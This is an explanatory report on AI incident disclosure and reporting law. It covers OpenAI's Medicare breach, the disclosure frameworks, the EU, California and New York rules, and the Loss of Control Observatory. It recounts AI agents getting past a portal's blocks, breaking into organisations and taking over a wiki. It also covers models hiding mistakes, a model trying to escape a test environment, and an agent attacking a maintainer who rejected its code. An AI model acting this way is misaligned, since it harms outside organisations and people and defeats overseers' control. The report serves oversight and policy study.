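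**The Medicare portal** publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an agent to research spending on medicines, and when the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent gained access anyway. It accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Ministers called the effects minor.

The Australian prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

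- 54 days passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, during a review of old test and training runs.
- Another 29 days passed before OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.
- The last nine days passed inside the Australian government, which needed five of them to confirm that the weakness was real.

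OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said disclosures in general were slow because the company had petabytes of logs to understand and was working with the organisations affected. Some delay in public disclosure is reasonable, because publishing a security hole before its owner has closed it could help others exploit it, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the agency that has to close it.

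Services Australia, the agency that was breached, also wanted to limit disclosure. On 18 September its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The public found out on 24 September, when the prime minister announced it. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* says the government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of the review that followed, including one to consider making reports of AI incidents compulsory.

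After the Hugging Face breach, **Anthropic** reviewed more than 141,000 test runs for similar cases involving its own models and found the three break-ins (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The oldest had gone unnoticed for about three months. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth. It concluded that in all four cases its models had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to hide what they did.

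Neither company seems to have been watching closely enough to catch these incidents as they happened. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic found its first three incidents, by searching old logs after the Hugging Face breach prompted them to. The number of known incidents in a given month therefore depends partly on how hard the companies have searched since.

### How OpenAI chooses what to publish

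In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers. The researchers counted about 17,000 posts on a site that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the takeover but had not disclosed it. The company said the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

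On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then investigate it and decide whether to make it public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve, but has no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

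The complex cases include those that affect other organisations, such as the Medicare breach. This would explain why the six reports left the breach out, even though OpenAI had emailed the Australian agency six days earlier. OpenAI intends to give an initial notice in such cases "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The framework therefore sets no deadline for the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake, while its firmest deadlines are for cases that mostly concern OpenAI.

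*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported four more cases on 16 October, which brought the total to 19. OpenAI rated two of the four "critical" but took months to discover and disclose them.

The company also decides what to call an event. OpenAI's agents had used several US government websites in ways the company had not expected, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach. OpenAI may be right, but outsiders can't check without the logs.

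OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four cover different kinds of incident, so the totals don't show that OpenAI's models behave worse. Anthropic's four are all break-ins at outside organisations, while OpenAI's 19 include cases of models hiding mistakes or passing files to one another without permission. OpenAI also publishes under a framework designed to produce more reports. A company that discloses more than its rivals gets more of the bad headlines, which may be one reason both companies told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. For now they can choose whether to report (Computertrends, *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*).

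### Nineteen cases and tens of thousands of events

Ten days after OpenAI published its framework, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining a much larger number of events, tens of thousands, in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources, who knew of no real-world harm from most of the events.

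It is tempting to compare the two numbers and conclude that OpenAI has published fewer than one in a thousand of its incidents. But they count different things:

| | The 19 cases | The tens of thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Whose models | OpenAI's | OpenAI's and Anthropic's |
| What counts as one | A written-up case, which can contain many events | Apparently a single event |
| What gets in | Cases that OpenAI decided to publish | Problematic actions in tests and in real use, including failed attempts |
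| Purpose of the tests | Mostly ordinary training and evaluation | Includes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour |

Incident counts depend heavily on the unit. The wiki takeover is one episode, but counting each post would make it about 17,000 events. One of OpenAI's first six reports covers 27 separate sets of notes into which a model had inserted stray instructions, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The UK's AI Security Institute also counted 19 in August, but these were individual actions by an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model, unrelated to OpenAI's 19 cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

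Even rare misbehaviour adds up because companies run their models through hundreds of thousands of tests or more, according to Mills's sources. Anthropic designed an experiment in which its Opus 5.5 model could not finish its task without escaping from a closed test environment, and reported that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, though ordinary use would presumably produce far fewer.

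Most of the tens of thousands would therefore be hazards at worst under the OECD's definitions, and many failed attempts inside a closed test might not even qualify as hazards. They are useful for safety work, as near misses are in aviation, but they can't be added to a count of people harmed.

Neither number measures how often models misbehave. OpenAI warned that its reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of frequency, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). One of the reports did include a more informative figure. OpenAI found that 2.15% of the notes it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour, compared with 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, Mediafax reports. If OpenAI's monitoring was equally good at catching these instructions in both models, they became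 about eight times rarer, which the number of published cases could not have shown.

### Why incidents rarely appear in securities filings

Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange have to publish information that matters to investors, so their filings are one place to look for AI incidents. In the US, they must report certain important events soon after they happen, on a form called an 8-K. Researchers counted 7,856 such filings about AI from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals and partnerships. Safety rarely came up, although the researchers had not yet analysed the full texts.

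This doesn't show that any company broke a rule. American law doesn't require a listed company to report everything that goes wrong. It generally requires disclosure of certain facts if they are "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably consider them important. If a company with annual revenue of $300 billion paid $10 million to settle a lawsuit over a chatbot's advice, the payment would be about 0.003% of that revenue. An investor could reasonably ignore a payment that small, even if somebody had died.

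It is also unclear how the rules apply to AI. Since 2023 the SEC has required companies to report material cybersecurity incidents, but a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice involves no cyberattack. Strauss, OReilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, proposed that the SEC define material AI incidents, and gave systematic model failures and major outages as examples.

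To show that a company had broken the disclosure rules, a researcher would have to establish for each incident that a specific rule applied, that the incident was material and that the company left it out. A sharp fall in the share price when the news came out would be some evidence that investors cared. But even if every company complied, most AI harm would be missing from the filings, because the rules exist to protect shareholders, and companies with no publicly traded securities generally don't have to file such reports.

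## Designing a duty to report AI incidents

A law on AI incidents can make companies report harm to people, which securities law requires only when the harm matters to investors. By the end of 2026, the EU, California and New York had each passed an AI incident law. These laws have produced almost no public data yet, so the best evidence on designing a reporting duty comes from industries that have had one for decades.

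Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine such industries in the US, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and health care. They break the design of a reporting system into seven choices: its goal, who reports to whom, which types of incident count, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what happens after a report arrives.

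### Learning from failures or punishing them

A reporting system can help an industry learn from its failures, or it can help the state hold somebody responsible for them. These goals conflict because an engineer who expects an honest account of a fault to lead to a fine will write a vague one or none at all. But if reports have no consequences, a company can file them and change nothing. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely pursue both goals, and suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

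NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation workers, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since the 1970s. NASA can't punish anyone, and it removes names from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish people, has promised not to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents or crimes. A pilot who drifted off the assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it.

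The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received more than two million reports. Its main weakness is that reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often things go wrong.

A duty to report may also make companies more accountable. Kesari (2023), whom Wei and Heim cite, studied state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care to prevent breaches they would have to report.

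### Who reports, and to whom

The facts about an AI incident are often spread across several organisations. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the hospital knows about the injury, the company that runs the chatbot has a record of the conversation, and the developer of the underlying model knows whether a recent update changed its answers. A reporting duty that applies only to the developer may never produce a report, because the developer may not know that anybody was hurt.

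The FAA keeps records of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife, and one study estimated that they covered 91% of all such collisions. Most reports came through one central system, and the rest came through at least ten others.

Consumers seldom report product problems to the government. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. A government hotline for AI harm would probably miss most complaints unless the law also required companies to pass on the serious ones.

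The next choice is whether a regulator should receive the reports. A regulator can order a company to fix the fault. But companies speak more freely to a body that can't fine them, and regulators sometimes prefer not to collect reports that could make them look bad.

The nearest American equivalent to NASA's role would be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, but it is poorly equipped for the job. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and it has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said its staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. NASA's system works partly because pilots see NASA as independent, and a centre that answers to the White House would struggle to earn the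 same trust.

Having too many recipients for reports also causes problems. At least 22 American federal agencies have imposed a total of 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents, and some of these duplicate each other. Oil spills and railway accidents are simpler to report, because people contact only the Coast Guard's National Response Center, whose staff forward the report to the right agency.

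### Which events count

Wei and Heim distinguish three types of incident. In a safety incident, an AI system harms people or property. In a security incident, an outsider compromises the system. In a rights incident, the system violates someone's rights, for example by discriminating against them.

Security incidents need separate handling because a detailed report of a security hole can help attackers, while one of a safety hazard mostly helps other companies avoid it. But one event can belong to all three types. If someone tricks a benefits agency's chatbot into altering claimants' records, and families lose their payments as a result, three separate systems might each record only part of the event.

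In October 2026 three American agencies, the National Security Agency, the standards agency NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA, added another category, the "control incident", in voluntary advice to companies that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies don't treat this as the primary cause of a control incident.

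It makes sense for engineers to distinguish an agent that acts on its own initiative from one that follows an attacker's orders, because the two faults need different repairs. But the distinction would be a poor rule for counting harm, because a government office that receives 20 false forms from an agent has the same work to do in either case.

Vague rules give companies room to avoid reporting, whatever the category. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was unclear about which documents on defects it required, carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One later recalled cars for the faults it had disputed. Precise rules can also leave gaps. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then didn't disclose breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw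 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

### Near misses

Most safety incidents hurt nobody. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A law that requires reports only of actual harm therefore leaves out most of the available warnings.

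That ratio is also the best argument against requiring companies to report near misses. At 300 near misses for each harmful event, a company with five harmful events a year would have to write up 1,500 near misses, and the regulator would have to read them. AI agents could produce far more, since a single model can attempt something forbidden thousands of times during testing. Companies would need to group repeated attempts into one report with a count, or the serious cases would be hard to find.

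The three agencies define a near miss as an event that created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident, and they invite companies to share such events. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a collection of near misses can show which safeguards fail repeatedly. In September, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* went further than the agencies and recommended making near-miss reports compulsory. The safety literature that Wei and Heim reviewed agrees that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses.

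### Compulsory or voluntary

Voluntary reporting depends on goodwill, and ASRS may be hard to copy. The Federal Railroad Administration tried, and had NASA run the new system, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part. Some later left because they thought it didn't work. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, because they compete fiercely, are reluctant to share technical details, and mostly lack the trade unions that help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

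Mandatory reporting produces more reports, but they can still be incomplete and hard to compare. Since 2021 an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and advanced driver assistance. A company can only report crashes it hears about, so a carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data after a crash will report more crashes than an equally safe carmaker whose vehicles don't. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold parts as confidential business information, and Tesla has used this to keep crash descriptions from the public. The order also doesn't require companies to report miles driven, so the reports alone can't be used to compare how often different cars crash per mile.

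Reporting on medical devices combines both approaches. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days, while doctors and patients can choose to report. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. According to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports the FDA receives.

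The FDA warns that MAUDE's reports can be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that they should not be used to calculate how often a device fails. For years, the FDA also kept reports out of MAUDE under a scheme that let manufacturers file summaries. It released more than five million of them in 2019. MAUDE is also less suited to detecting bias than malfunctions, because if software misses tumours slightly more often in one group of patients, no single scan will look like a malfunction.

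On this evidence, mandatory reporting makes sense for the most serious harm, where a missing report matters most and incidents are rare enough to investigate. Reporting of less serious harm can be voluntary.

### Names, and what happens to a report

A reporting system can be open, confidential or anonymous. In a confidential system, the staff know who reported but keep it secret. In an anonymous one, not even the staff know. Anonymity protects an employee who fears being fired, but it often prevents investigators from asking follow-up questions, so confidentiality is usually better for an engineer who knows why a model failed. A company that is legally required to report has to identify itself, because otherwise nobody could enforce the requirement.

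Keeping names secret doesn't remove the fear of being sued. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. GovAI therefore recommends piloting safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The protection should cover only the report, so that a family whose son died could still sue using other evidence. Otherwise, companies could escape liability for a harm by reporting it.

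A report is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents, publishes their causes and recommends changes, but it cannot regulate. Airlines and manufacturers cooperate partly because it gives them access to the findings. AI has no such body. EU rules do not require independent investigations of AI incidents, and GovAI notes that the investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and limited.

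Investigators also need evidence. The American practices of October 2026 advise companies to keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agent did, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve. Otherwise a company could report on time without having kept the logs needed to check its report.

### Three channels and one form

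Dixon and Frase (2024), researchers at CSET, looked at health care, transport and cybersecurity and concluded that no single reporting channel was enough. Their paper, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommends three channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs could report anything they found. An independent board would investigate the worst cases.

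Their main evidence comes from American health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and left researchers with data they couldn't compare. They propose that one authority set minimum requirements, which each agency could adapt. For example, a hospital regulator might add questions about the patient, and a transport regulator questions about the road.

The regulator can also check reports from the three channels against one another. If ten families report that a chatbot harmed a relative and the company has reported two cases, the regulator can ask the company about the difference. This only works if somebody matches up reports of the same case.

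The OECD has designed a form that could serve all three channels. Its common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 fields in eight groups, only some of them compulsory:

| Group | What it covers, for example |
|---|---|
| Incident metadata | Title, description and date |
| Harm details | Type of harm and how severe it was |
| People and planet | Who was affected |
| Economic context | Industry and business function |
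| Data and input | What data the system used |
| AI model | What kind of model it was |
| Task and output | What the system did and how autonomously |
| Other information | Anything else relevant to the incident |

A rejected job applicant could fill in the first three groups but would know almost nothing about the data or the model, which is a good reason not to make every field compulsory. A developer could fill in the fields about the data and the model but might not know who was affected. If both use the same form, an analyst can combine their reports.

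### What the law requires

In early December 2026 the main rules stood as follows:

| Rule | Who must tell whom | About what | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems tell national authorities | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
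| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" tell the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers tell a state office | Safety incidents | 72 hours | From 2027 |
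| White House demand | AI developers tell the federal government | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | No stated penalties |
| Australia's plans | AI companies tell the government | Cybersecurity incidents, possibly also misbehaviour by models | "Rapidly" | Not yet law |

**The EU** has the broadest definition. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a provider can send an incomplete report and add details later. Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, so it will have little effect until the postponed duties for those systems begin. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose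 models and already applies.

**California's SB 53** has a much higher threshold. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The California State Assembly summarises this as a risk that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, though the final law also counts serious injuries. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

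After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, Engadget reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

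SB 53 covers few companies. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation, reported in Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

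The public will see little of what California receives, because *SB 53* exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report from 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, but the law calls for anonymised and aggregated information. With so few companies and such a high threshold, the first report may contain no incidents. An empty report would show very little about whether AI had hurt anyone in California.

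**New York's** RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's definitions but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this with the longer deadlines elsewhere. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California's approach has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. They see such laws mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

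**The White House** demand is harder to classify, but it is best read as strong political pressure, because the task force that issued it is not a regulator. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its test models had submitted false visa applications, the administration's Super Intelligence Force said that companies had to notify the government and repair any harm. Its statement called this a national security obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). About a week later, Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, said it was still considering compulsory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

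By November officials had eased the pressure and were urging agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that companies would report more, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' account of a Bloomberg story. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is designing the reporting system, and the task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

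No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents. H.R. 9333, a House bill, has not become law. Federal legislation on AI incident reporting is stalled in Congress, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine incident reporting with independent audits and override some state law, according to the LessWrong post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*.

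Australia plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to notify the government rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not said how many days "rapidly" means.

A deadline also has less effect if it starts only when the company notices the incident. In the Medicare case, California's 15-day deadline, counted from when OpenAI recorded the breach, would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian agency. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August. But neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents, as OpenAI has now proposed in California.

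### Four cases

The rules look very different from the point of view of the people harmed. Here is what they would require in four invented cases:

| Case | Who must report | By when | Would the public find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake advert costs a widow her savings | Probably nobody | No deadline | Only if she tells a reporter, or as one case in a fraud total |
| A hiring tool unlawfully rejects women | In the EU, the tool's provider, once the postponed duties apply; elsewhere nobody | 15 days after becoming aware | Probably not from the report |
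| A man dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him | In the EU, probably the developer of the underlying model, if it is one with systemic risk; elsewhere probably nobody | Without undue delay | Probably only from a lawsuit or his family |
| An AI agent enters a government computer system | In the US, its developer, at the White House's demand; in Australia, nobody yet | "Immediately" in the US | If the company or the government announces it |

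**The deepfake scam** would probably go unreported under all of these rules. Software that makes fake videos is not on the EU's high-risk list. The widow's loss could count as serious harm to property under Article 55, but nobody is likely to find out which model made the video, so no developer would know it had something to report. California's $1 billion threshold is far above her loss. Her loss is most likely to be counted if she files a police complaint and the form asks about AI.

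**The hiring tool** is the case Article 73 fits best, because the article covers breaches of fundamental rights as well as injuries. But a woman the tool rejects can't see that it accepted 30% of men and 20% of women. Somebody has to compare the groups, and the 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider or the employer becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never made the comparison might never have to report, unless other duties in the Act forced it to test the tool. The authority receiving a report has to inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights, but Article 73 doesn't require it to publish the case.

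**The suicide** raises the problem of causation again. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover a chatbot that encouraged the man, but the developer would first have to learn that he had died. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models have promised to report deaths within 10 days. Under SB 53, the death probably doesn't count as a reportable incident, because a chatbot that gives terrible advice hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control.

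Another California law, SB 243, comes closer. From July 2027 it requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number would be useful, but it doesn't measure deaths. It could rise because more users were in danger or because the chatbot had got better at noticing them.

**The agent in a government system** gets the most attention from governments, although the direct harm in the recent cases was small. The legal duty to report it is still limited. In California, a break-in that injures nobody has to be reported only if it reveals a catastrophic risk. In the EU, it has to be reported only if it causes one of the four listed harms, although OpenAI did notify the EU about the Hugging Face incident. In the US, politics currently determines whether the public learns of a break-in. After the visa applications, Clayton demanded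 that Anthropic be fully transparent with the public as well as the affected organisations, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. A less embarrassing case might not lead to the same demand.

### Whether to begin with security incidents

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents. This is practical because governments already have cybersecurity agencies that know how to receive confidential reports, and a break-in usually leaves logs. The organisation whose system an AI agent entered also wants to know, so it is clear whom to notify. Security reporting can help ordinary people too, as the fall in identity theft complaints suggests.

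The objection is that the first three of the four cases are not security incidents, because nobody breaks into a system when a fake video persuades a widow to invest, a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot encourages a suicide. Only one of the six mechanisms of harm that CSET identified is an attack on an AI system. A government that counted only security incidents could publish accurate figures and still miss most of the people AI had hurt. It might also conclude that AI mainly endangers companies and governments, because those would be the victims it recorded.

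Taking the stages in McGregor's order is still reasonable if the law sets a date for the next stage. Without a date, reporting could easily stay at the first stage. Every American state had a law on reporting data breaches by 2018, but eight years later no state has a general duty to report harm done by algorithms.

Deaths and serious injuries should come next. They are rare enough for officials to read every report, and they are easier to agree on than distress or discrimination. The FDA's rules for medical devices show how to avoid part of the liability problem. A manufacturer must report when it receives information that reasonably suggests its device may have contributed to a death, but the report is not an admission that the device did. An AI law could work the same way. A complaint from the man's family would then require the company to report, even before anyone had established whether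 the chatbot caused his suicide.

Companies would probably still not report most fraud and discrimination, because the developer often can't see the victim. Adding a question about AI to the complaint forms that police and banks already use would probably find more fraud cases than a new duty on developers. Detecting discrimination requires regularly comparing how a system treats different groups, because one rejected applicant can't detect a difference in rejection rates from their own case.

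## Measuring harm from user reports, company usage data and surveys

Some harm from AI is too common, too private or too slight to reach a newspaper or a regulator. A newspaper won't report that someone lost an afternoon because a coding assistant falsely reported running a test. A teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude of her may tell nobody. A man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him may be grateful and so won't complain. Public posts by users, company logs and surveys can each reveal some of these cases.

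### How the Loss of Control Observatory finds its cases

The Loss of Control Observatory searches X for posts in which users show an AI system acting against their wishes. By late August 2026 it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). More than 300 of them came in July, nearly twice as many as in June.

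Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the prototype for their study of scheming. They search for posts that mention AI together with words for deception or disobedience, or with expressions of shock. A post must also contain an image or a link to a shared conversation, because the researchers want to see the exchange itself and not just somebody's description of it. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 this search returned about 3.4 million posts, which then went through three steps:

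1. A cheap language model discards posts that clearly have nothing to do with the subject, with instructions to keep borderline ones. This left 183,420.
2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads each post and its screenshots and grades the evidence from 0 to 9. Its instructions are to choose the lower grade when unsure, and to assume an ordinary mistake when in doubt. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
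3. Software groups posts about the same event, and the researchers check the 14 most widely shared cases by hand. This left 698 incidents.

| Grade | What it means, roughly | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or of uncertain credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
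| 8 | As above, but more severe or more clearly strategic | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of something serious | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the incidents got the lowest passing score. If the researchers had required a minimum score of 6, they would have reported 182 incidents, and with a minimum of 7, only 30. They published the breakdown, so readers can apply their own minimum.

In the only incident that scored 8, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular software library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the library, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. The collection also includes a lawsuit over a murder-suicide, which alleges that a chatbot encouraged a vulnerable person's paranoid beliefs. That case scored lower because the grade measures how convincingly a post shows scheming. The model scores harm separately, but the total of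 698 doesn't depend on that score.

The grading looks fairly reliable. Two experts who graded 52 posts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. But the researchers chose those posts to include every type of behaviour they had identified, whereas only about one in 200 of the posts the model normally grades scores 5 or more. A sample of 52 is too small to detect a mistake that the model makes once in 1,000 posts. Among 183,420 posts, such a mistake would produce about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895.

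Some of the posts may also be fake, since anyone can doctor a screenshot. The researchers tell the model to give lower scores to jokes, advertising and implausible claims, but acknowledge that some fakes may get through. Links to shared conversations are more reliable evidence because users can't edit them.

### What a rise in reports can mean

Between the first and last month of the study, monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first step rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3. So a general increase in complaining about AI explains only part of the rise.

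A steady rate of grading mistakes doesn't explain the increase either. If the model wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the posts it graded, it would have added about 31 false incidents in the first month and 53 in the last. Without them, the count would still have risen nearly eightfold, from about 34 to about 266.

But people were also using AI differently by the end. During those months, several companies released models that were better at working as agents, and OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents, came out in November. A programmer who asked a chatbot for snippets of code in October might have been giving an agent 20 tasks a day by March, and the agent could make a mistake in each one, such as deleting the wrong folder. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of this growth in use from the effects of changes in the models' behaviour or in users' reporting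 habits.

The Observatory's count also depends on who posts on X. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, who use agents more than most people and know how to read a log. A hospital clerk whose software ignores an instruction may not notice, or may not be allowed to post a screenshot. If agents spread to offices like the clerk's, incidents could increase without appearing in the count.

Most of the near-doubling in July was a recovery from a quieter June. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which runs the Observatory, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The previous peak, in March, was 10.5 a day. If the March figure also covers 30 days, the totals are about 315 incidents for March and 339 for the later period. Chance alone would often produce a difference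 that large between two months with the same underlying rate.

Databases built from news reports barely record these cases. The OECD's monitor has a single entry for the July incidents, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), because it groups news articles and the newspapers were all reporting the Observatory's total. July therefore adds more than 300 to the Observatory's count and one to the OECD's.

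*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, treats the Observatory as evidence that the approach can work at scale, but warns that public sources alone have "real limits". Posts on X are useful for discovering that a behaviour happens. Measuring how often it happens also requires counting the tasks in which it didn't, and only the companies can do that.

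### Stating how well each entry is supported

Another way to deal with doubtful reports is to keep them and label them. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public website, does this for cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since the start of 2023:

| Grade | What the evidence is | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as logs or a recording | 146 |
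| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks machine-written | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's own claim | 33 |

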